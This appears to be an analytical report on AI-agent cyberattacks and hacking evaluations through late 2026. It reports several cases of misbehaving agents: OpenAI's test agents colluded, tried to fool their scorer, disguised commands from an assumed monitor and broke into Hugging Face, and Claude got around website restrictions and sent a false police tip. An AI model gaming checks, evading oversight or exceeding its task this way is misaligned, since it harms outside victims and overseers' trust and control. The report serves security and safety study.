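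Some details support Anthropic's account. Anthropic reported that most of the intrusions failed and that Claude invented results, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to advertise a powerful model. It also shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, some of whom could contradict it. None of this confirms the percentage, which rests on Anthropic's word.

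### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a faster operation. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to collect thousands of passwords and other login credentials belonging to third parties. The theft took less than six hours, an average of at least one credential every eleven seconds if the total was 2,000 or more.

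The attacker set up a group of agents with an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). So a person chose the first victim, got in before the agents started and told them in general terms what to do. The agents then searched for credentials and dealt with technical problems without an operator. ITPro reports that AI also helped plan and build the campaign.

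Google's published account doesn't establish whether anyone was watching during those six hours, or what the thief did with the credentials afterwards. The number measures only how much the agents collected. Some of the credentials may not have worked, so the harm could be much smaller.

Google did not consider this a fully autonomous attack. In the same report, it said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, though its November report superseded that assessment. One Chinese-linked group had tried to build such a system with Gemini, but Google disabled the group's accounts and other resources before it got further.

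### Five attacks in Switzerland

Switzerland's first confirmed cases came from victims' reports, not from an AI company or a security firm's investigation. According to the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory of 24 November 2026, AI agents had compromised the victim's systems in every case known by then. But two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded.

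The Hacker News reports that the attacks caused no major disruption and that nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the victims. The agency has not explained why its count changed. A failed attack may have come to light in the two days between the counts.

The attackers used a type of agent that plans and carries out its own next steps, and can switch to another known method when a defence blocks it. The AI would therefore have chosen most of the steps. The Swiss agency has not published who picked the victims, whether the agents waited for approval, or what the attackers wanted, so the five attacks could be semi-autonomous or autonomous.

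The Swiss agency's four successes out of five can't be compared directly with GTG-1002's handful out of 30, because Anthropic could see Claude's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. The Swiss agency relied on voluntary reports, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so the agents may have failed against hundreds of others.

Schütz also said that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, Constantin (2026) reported in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. The flaws his agency describes are easy-to-guess passwords and known vulnerabilities. It now wants organisations to install critical fixes for internet-facing systems within 24 hours, while the American agency recommends three days for the most urgent cases.

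### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

In October 2026 someone used CyberStrikeAI, a freely available tool for penetration testing, mainly against organisations in Japan. The tool divided the work among 44 agents and could automate an intrusion from the first survey to the theft of data and a written report. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese, were targets of "validation activity", in which the agents tested whether suspected weaknesses were real. The number of successful intrusions is not public.

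The security company Trend Micro found the operation by analysing a server that the attacker had left exposed. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) compares it with two other attacks on Japan in which people did much more of the work. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to help plan it and write tools. The campaign lasted 24 days, and the attacker stole property records and emails from a server that still had its default password. In the other, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to help write the tools.

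TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that all three cases shared Chinese-language features. That is weak evidence about who was responsible, and Trend Micro found no evidence that the same person was behind them.

Someone must have set CyberStrikeAI up and given it a purpose, but the published findings don't show who chose each target or approved each step. There is a hint in related attacks that used a similar tool, ARTEX, against Japanese companies and South Korean financial firms the same autumn. *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), by the Japanese security company GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, describes one ARTEX server that had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The security company then found six more servers running AI attacks, each concentrating on certain industries. Several of these industries sold digital gifts or reward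 points, which a thief can probably resell.

An agent that picked targets only by how easy they were to break into would be unlikely to produce such a tidy pattern. People probably chose the country and the industry, and may have left the agents to find a way into each company. The same could be true of CyberStrikeAI, since so many of its targets were in Japan, but this is only an inference from another group of attacks.

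These tools are spreading. A Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). There may be fewer attackers than servers, since one attacker can run many, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

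### More targets for each attacker

The biggest change at this degree of autonomy may be how many targets one person can handle. If each of GTG-1002's approvals took 2 to 20 minutes, the range in Anthropic's two examples, the four to six approvals per target would take 8 minutes to 2 hours, and all 30 targets would take 4 to 60 hours of an operator's time. One person could do that in a week or two. This estimate leaves out setting up the software and checking Claude's claims, which may have taken longer than the approvals. But studying and attacking 30 organisations by hand would take a team.

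Speed matters most once the intruder is inside. A six-hour theft can begin after the security staff go home and end before they return, so an alert is useful only if a person or program acts on it that night. John Hultquist of Google expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Limiting what each account can reach still helps after a break-in, but installing fixes quickly doesn't.

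AI's effect on the skill attackers need is less certain. Anthropic concluded from GTG-1002 that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks, but it described this group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case shows what AI did for a capable team. The Japanese cases are better evidence that attackers need less skill, because GTG-1002 had to build its own software to connect Claude to hacking tools, while a year later anyone could download CyberStrikeAI, which does a similar job. Running such a tool still takes some knowledge, but much less than building one.

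Attackers using AI still exploit the same kinds of weakness as before. Trend Micro's researchers wrote that AI has given attackers a larger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The Hacker News reports that Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks use familiar weaknesses such as default passwords, and the NCSC thinks the change is in their speed, persistence and low cost.

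People still decide what an attack is for, provide what it needs and use the results. An attack that relies on an AI model needs access to it, which GTG-1002 lost when Anthropic banned its Claude accounts. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 gave other teams its access to the breached networks once the first intrusions had collected the intelligence it wanted.

Checking the AI's findings is the human job most likely to shrink, but some parts of it will shrink faster than others. Software can test whether a password works, and Claude was already testing some passwords in 2025. Judging whether a stolen document is worth anything is harder, because an agent would need to know what the intelligence service already has and what it is trying to find out.

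## Attacks reported to have run without a person

By December 2026, several public reports described attacks in which no person seems to have approved anything after the AI started. In some, a person launched the attack and left the AI to carry it out. In others, nobody ordered an attack, and the AI began one while it was supposed to be doing another task.

### What Google found on the server

Google disclosed exploit_agent, an AI agent, on 16 November 2026. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that analysts found it on an exposed staging server, a machine used to prepare software before it is put to use. The agent had access to several AI models, some from leading companies and some running locally. When the maker of a popular web application published a fix, exploit_agent looked for the flaw it fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it.

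The same server held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that an intruder leaves on a web server to control it later. One script deleted other attackers' webshells, so the operator evidently expected to find rivals on the same sites.

The stolen data shows that someone broke into real organisations, but not that exploit_agent did all of it, because a person could have run the password-guessing scripts by hand. The configuration file contains a comment describing the project as a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out.

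Data about the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A person may have chosen them, or the web applications that exploit_agent could attack may have happened to be popular with French publishers and schools.

Google called the operators Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code. Riley quotes one with an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat", which sounds a lot like an AI coding assistant addressing its user. If an assistant wrote the file, it probably used Russian because the user typed in Russian. Either way, the comments are decent evidence that the operators speak Russian, though someone could have planted them. Millions of people outside Russia speak the language, so the comments are poor evidence of nationality. Google did not name a group or a government.

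### How much Google claimed

Press accounts of exploit_agent disagree about how much of the attack ran without a person. Otto made the broadest claim, that AI ran the attack from end to end "without a human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion". Riley wrote only that the system turned security patches into exploits with no human in the loop, and Markovic wrote only that the operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, made the weakest claim, that the system could chain these operations together with "limited" human intervention.

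The report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group. In its key sentence, which Otto quotes, Google said it had seen attackers "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". This supports the narrower reading, because it covers how attackers get into a system but not what they do afterward. The phrase "fully automated cyberattack" is from Otto's article.

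Google added to the confusion by announcing the findings to a wider audience under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), on a page that also promotes its security product, Google AI Threat Defense. A reader who saw only the headline would expect evidence of complete attacks.

The part that Google did describe is still large. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that preparing, delivering and using an exploit took an average of 54% of the attackers' resources in thirteen famous attacks. The share was probably lower for exploit_agent, because it started from published fixes.

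The narrower reading also fits Google's statement of 8 September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack "pipeline" in use. If a pipeline means the path from a published fix to a break-in, exploit_agent was the first one Google saw, though it may have been running before September without Google knowing.

Most of the other tools in the November report did less. Riley describes attackers using open-source agents to automate separate steps of an intrusion. One intrusion, against the American aerospace sector, used a tool called CAIRN. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX, the tool behind some of the autumn's attacks in Japan, since at least August. Their targets included organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Markovic says these tools can exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics depending on how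 the target responds. It is unclear whether exploit_agent changed tactics once it was inside a website.

### The agent that attacked Perplexity

On 2 December Perplexity, an AI search company, reported that an agent had spent about two weeks trying to break into its systems. The attacker used a tool called CAIRN. According to Faisal (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials*, the operator gave the tool only a goal. If the numbers in the title of ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) are right, a person wrote one instruction and the agents turned it into 276 tasks.

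The goal was to steal credentials for using two leading AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to such models. Only the method was unusual, since thieves had been stealing AI access for some time.

From 24 to 28 October the agent created throwaway accounts and looked around quietly. On 2 November it became much more aggressive, and Perplexity's own AI agent platform flagged a surge of new accounts. Most coverage repeated the figure in *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes* (Abdullahi, 2026), which works out at an average of about 62 requests a second. ThreatRoundup also gives a rate of over 200 a second. That could be the rate at the busiest moments, but it can't be the average, because the agent would then have sent all 48,000 requests in under four minutes.

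Perplexity blocked all of an AI agent's attempts to breach it, but the attacker had more success against two other companies, according to files on a server that the attacker had left exposed. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent stole secrets from both. Faisal writes more cautiously that the attacker "appears to have breached" them. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent never got the Bedrock access it was looking for.

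Perplexity sells AI agents and credits one of them with raising the alarm, so it has something to gain from a story about a formidable AI attacker. But it had better evidence than most victims, since it could compare its own records with the attacker's files. Its account is weakest on what happened after the first instruction. A person could have watched the agent, or paused and restarted it, without giving it a new goal. The change of pace on 2 November could have been the agent's decision or the operator's.

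### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models, although nobody had set a goal of attacking it. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data.

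The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks, because nobody had noticed that the vulnerability involved couldn't be exploited in the required way. These agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep all the agents apart, but on 8 July one of the agents set up a shared message board. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

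*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any of the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, grew out of this search. About 700 agents took part.

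The Decoder reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not include the check the agents were guarding against, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

One agent did much of the organising. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, so agents rather than people held the vetoes in this attack.

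Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused to take part and called the plan malicious.

Akamai, which sells security services, describes a two-and-a-half-day intrusion into Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems its users depend on. The attack involved 17,600 recorded actions, about one every 12 seconds, with nobody directing them, and it also took over a machine belonging to an uninvolved outsider. Akamai describes a single agent, but METR counted about 700. METR's count is the better guide to how many agents took part because METR had the attackers' messages, while Hugging Face could record only what happened on its own machines.

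The agents were seeking information about a test rather than a ransom, which probably limited the damage. Their activity extended beyond Hugging Face. On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

METR's investigation did not cover that later incident, because OpenAI had set 13 July as the last day in scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that any important removals were disclosed in it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material, METR had AI agents do much of the reading, though it called them "often-unreliable". Its figures for messages and participants should be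 fairly reliable. Its finding about motive requires more interpretation, but is based on reasoning that the agents under investigation wrote down at the time.

### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic reported less dramatic cases on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

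In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The false tip hardly counts as a cyberattack, because the website existed to receive tips from the public and Claude did not need to break into anything to send one. Getting around a restriction on a government website is closer to an attack. How close depends on whether the restriction was meant to keep people out or only to guide ordinary visitors.

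The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### Which of these attacks were autonomous

A loose definition would call an attack autonomous if AI runs an exploit without human approval. A strict one also requires the AI to adapt and the rest of the attack to run without human decisions. The cases differ in which of these definitions they meet and in the answers to the five questions about aim, steps, execution, the unexpected and upkeep.

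| | exploit_agent | Agent that attacked Perplexity | Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Claude's unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and target | Person, though the software may have narrowed the choice | Person set the goal, and it is unclear who picked the victims | AI | Person set a harmless task, AI went beyond it |
| Choice of steps | AI, as far as the exploit | AI | AI | AI |
| Carrying out | AI, as far as the exploit | AI | AI | AI |
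| The unexpected | Unclear | Apparently AI | AI | AI |
| Supplies | Person | Person | OpenAI, unintentionally | Anthropic, unintentionally |
| Autonomous in the loose sense? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it was an attack |
| Autonomous in the strict sense? | Not shown | Probably, at the two breached companies | Yes | Doubtful |

The break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous attack, and the best documented case. People started the agents for a test, but the agents themselves picked the victim, divided up the work and carried on for days. The case may not show much about what criminals can do, since few of them could afford to run tens of thousands of agents on unreleased models.

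The Perplexity case is the better guide to ordinary crime, because anyone can download CAIRN and the operator seems to have contributed little more than a goal and the money to run it. The attack on Perplexity itself had no result, so it was at most an autonomous attempt. The break-ins at the two other companies matter more, but the public knows almost nothing about them. If the operator stepped in to help with either one, that attack was semi-autonomous.

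The public evidence does not settle whether exploit_agent meets the strict definition. Google may have evidence of what the system did inside the French websites, but its published claim covers only the exploit. The scripts on the server suggest that someone had prepared the later steps in advance, which would make those steps only automated.

None of these attacks would meet a standard that also required AI to obtain its own resources. This is clearest at Hugging Face, where the agents organised themselves impressively but ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. Activity wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many ended together. The agent that attacked Perplexity was looking for access to AI models, one of the main things an agent needs to operate. With that access, its operator could have run more agents at someone else's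 expense. There is no sign that the agent sought the access for its own use.

### Why the traces are so conspicuous

People discovered all of these attacks fairly quickly, and in most of them the AI generated a lot of conspicuous activity. Perplexity received 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, which would take a person sending one request every second more than 13 hours.

Agents are noisy partly because they can make thousands of attempts with little computing time. A skilled human intruder thinks before each attempt, since it takes effort and might set off an alarm. An instruction to find credentials doesn't include avoiding alarms, so an agent may keep trying regardless. Most of its attempts fail, and security software is good at detecting large numbers of failures.

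An agent that slows down to avoid detection also loses much of its usefulness. At one request a minute, the same 48,000 requests would take more than a month, and the target might change its systems or fix its flaws in the meantime. An attacker with hundreds of possible victims has little reason to wait that long for one.

Agents also leave behind a lot of writing, including their instructions, their plans and, when several work together, their messages to each other. Someone who gets hold of their server can read what they were trying to do, whereas a human intruder keeps most of that in their head.

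Access to an attacker's server has depended on the attacker leaving it exposed, as the operators of exploit_agent, the person who attacked Perplexity and the person who used CyberStrikeAI in Japan all did. This seriously biases the evidence. Attackers who can't secure a server are probably also the ones who let an agent make 60 requests a second, so the published cases may overstate how noisy autonomous attacks are. Nobody knows how many quieter attacks there have been.

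Some agents have already shown hints of quieter behaviour. The agent that attacked Perplexity kept its activity low for its first few days. OpenAI's agents worked hard to hide their actions from the scorer, and METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had managed to disguise some commands as different ones, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and they expected to lose points if it saw what they had done. An attacker who wanted an agent to hide from defenders would have to give it a similar reason. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as they and their underlying models improve.

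### Attribution when nobody meant to attack

Investigators usually try to identify who was behind an attack by combining technical traces with a guess about motive, which assumes that somebody wanted the result. For example, they suspect a foreign intelligence service if an intruder copies a defence ministry's files, and criminals if an intruder encrypts a hospital's records.

It still works for attacks that a person launches with AI. Whoever built exploit_agent wanted access to websites, and whoever attacked Perplexity wanted to use expensive AI models for free. Technical traces may become less useful, though. Analysts used to recognise some groups by their homemade tools and their habits at the keyboard. When many attackers download the same open-source agent and let it choose the steps, analysts can learn little from its habits about who is running it. The choice of victims and the text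 of the instructions then matter more, and in these two cases both revealed more than the attack technique did.

When nobody ordered an attack, guessing at the motive can mislead investigators. In mid-July, Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion by several hundred AI agents trying to get better marks in a test. The activity was persistent, continued through the night and was clearly well resourced, so a foreign government would have been a reasonable guess. No investigator could have worked out the real motive from Hugging Face's side alone.

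OpenAI's disclosure eventually identified the source, but the motive took longer to establish. METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and its finding on motive differed from what OpenAI had first said. Even an honest company can get its own agents' motives wrong at first, and a less honest one could easily have left them out.

The transcripts are therefore the most important evidence, and the company that ran the agents holds them. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The researchers would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how the agents' training led to it. The proposal is sensible, but a company can't log an incident it hasn't noticed, and agents that alter their own transcripts could make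 incidents harder to notice.

### Who is liable

Laws against hacking mostly punish people who mean to do it. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers those who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Robert Tappan Morris was convicted under it for releasing the Morris worm. He argued on appeal that he had never meant to cause damage, but the court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

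That reasoning covers most attacks that a person launches with AI. The operator of exploit_agent may never have seen a list of the websites it broke into, but Morris had no list either. A person who sets up a system to break into other people's computers intends the access, no matter who or what chooses the computers, so the practical problem is finding the operator.

Victims who can't find the operator may try to sue someone else, such as the developers of the open-source tool or the company whose model it used, but their case would be much weaker than one against the operator. CAIRN has a legal use in penetration testing, and its developers had no part in choosing Perplexity.

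The law is much harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents identified the attack as outside their task in their reasoning, but an AI agent can't be a defendant. OpenAI could be prosecuted, but nobody has shown that anyone there intended the access. A prosecutor would have to argue that running the test was itself a crime, which would be difficult because companies have good reasons to test what their models can do.

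California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day Google disclosed exploit_agent. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The court would have to decide what OpenAI should have expected and whether it took enough care, but the state's argument does not require anyone to have intended the attack.

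The state could point out that OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software and, according to Akamai, had deliberately switched off their safety filters. It could also cite earlier incidents during training, which METR mentions but did not investigate. OpenAI could answer that it had meant to isolate the agents and had no reason to expect hundreds of them to act together against another company. But it has called the break-in a "warning shot", which may make it much harder for the company to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

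The false tip in Philadelphia raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A person who knowingly sends the police false information about a murder can expect to be held responsible, but nobody knowingly sent this tip. The police objected most to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable". A company may not be able to foresee everything its agents will do, but it can check their actions afterwards and tell the people affected.

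## How far AI agents get on their own in tests

Tests show what agents can do alone more directly than reported attacks do. By December 2026, the best agents could take over a well-protected imitation of a company network without human help, in a test where nobody was trying to stop them.

### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find hidden text. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has found that models have become much better at them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

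A puzzle tests one skill at a time. Mahmoud Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems and rarely included the monitoring that real defenders use. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, found that public benchmarks also left out important parts of an attack, such as combining several exploits. They listed the best agents' scores on four benchmarks for generating attacks, which ranged from 0.2% to 54.5%, so a single percentage for AI's hacking ability would mean very little.

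Cyber ranges come closer to a real intrusion, because the agent has to plan, move between machines and recover when something fails. Testers can also run the same range many times and compare models. A live network has real users, forgotten machines and odd settings that no designer would think of. But the owner has to agree to the test, and testers can't reset it to exactly the same state for the next attempt.

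### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

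A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI deliberately left a weak route through The Last Ones for the models to find, but its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has none. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and many of the protections a careful company would use.

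The agents started with a network connection but no login. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that their one goal was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems, and that they received no advice on how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the test equipment cut its twelfth short.

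Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The headline gives the time of the fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of such a streak.

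How the models got in may matter more than the count. They formed and tested hypotheses about the protected systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It goes well beyond trying known techniques in turn, so an attack like this would easily meet the adaptation requirement that the old worms failed.

OpenAI puts a model in "Critical", its top risk category for hacking, if the model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks its results support the "Critical" rating, mainly because of the second criterion.

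Several details made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September onwards. The simulation also had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on. Thesis9 says the next version will test an outside start and an inside start separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

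Real products have been harder to break into. In September, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But it failed most of the "Medium" and "Hard" challenges and all of the "Elite" ones. The same model beat Zero Energy in every run it finished, so a perfect score on a range doesn't mean that a model can break into any system.

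The newest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three newer ranges. On one, Doing Life, Kimi finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also finished a harder version once.

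| Range | Model | Full completions | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | No defenders, weak protection |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | The same |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 | No defenders |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | Basic controls such as real-time antivirus |
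| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | The same |
| Zero Energy (no set route, so no fixed number of steps) | Claude Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Strong automated protection, no defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | The same |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | The same |

### Thirty-two steps in a row

A simple formula explains why long attacks used to defeat agents. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets through all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. For the 32 steps of The Last Ones,

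0.95³² ≈ 19% and 0.99³² ≈ 72%

so an agent that cut its failures from one step in twenty to one in a hundred would finish nearly four times as often.

The formula assumes that one failure ends the attack, but an agent in a range can usually try again. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time on each try and gets three tries per step. The chance of failing all three tries at a step is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.992³², or about 77%. With one try per step, it would be less than 0.1%. An agent that notices its mistakes can therefore get far into an attack even if it is fairly unreliable at individual steps.

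Extra tries help only if the agent does something different each time. An agent that doesn't understand a system will probably still fail at it on the third try, so failures should cluster at a few hard steps. Mythos Preview's April results fit this pattern. Under the simple formula, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would average about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged nearly 18, which suggests it handled the early steps reliably and got stuck on something later, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

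Attackers can also repeat the whole attack on other targets. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents don't have to be expert hackers to be effective, because each attempt costs little and a few successes pay for many failures. If an attack succeeds three times in ten, an attacker who tries it on five equally weak targets would have an 83% chance of taking over at least one.

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report said that agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. In ranges without defenders, the best models have overcome the last two problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, yet it kept track of enough of its earlier work to finish every run. An agent that repairs its own tools can also recover from more complex errors.

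The irrelevant commands are harder to judge, because AISI's published results for Zero Energy give times and costs but don't count wasted actions. In April, AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms, so the models had little reason to avoid unnecessary ones. The agent that sent Perplexity 48,000 requests in 13 minutes evidently wasted many of them.

### Trials on live networks

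In December 2025 Lin, Jones and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, their own system, which divides the work among several agents, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals.

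ARTEMIS found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct, which implies about eleven reports, two of them false alarms. The agents were good at checking many machines systematically and pursuing several leads at once. They raised more false alarms than the human professionals and struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

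Six existing agent systems also took part, and Lin and colleagues report that at least some of them did worse than most of the people. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage therefore came from the software around the model, which attackers can build too. However, the sample was small, with ten professionals on one network, and the participants were trying to find flaws rather than stay hidden for weeks and steal something.

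The second case was an unwelcome break-in at Anthropic. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The company said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

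The two companies therefore agree that Cathedral got in. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both have an interest in their version, since a dramatic break-in helps Cathedral, a startup, sell security, and Anthropic, which holds customers' data, benefits if the break-in looks minor.

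Anthropic's account of what stayed safe is consistent with Cathedral's account of what it reached. Salary records are sensitive even if nobody touched the models. The case is better evidence about live companies than any cyber range, because Anthropic had real staff and suppliers and strong reasons to protect itself. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because "under 12 hours" measures only speed, and a researcher may have chosen the supplier's software as the way in, which would have been one of the most important decisions.

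### Time horizons

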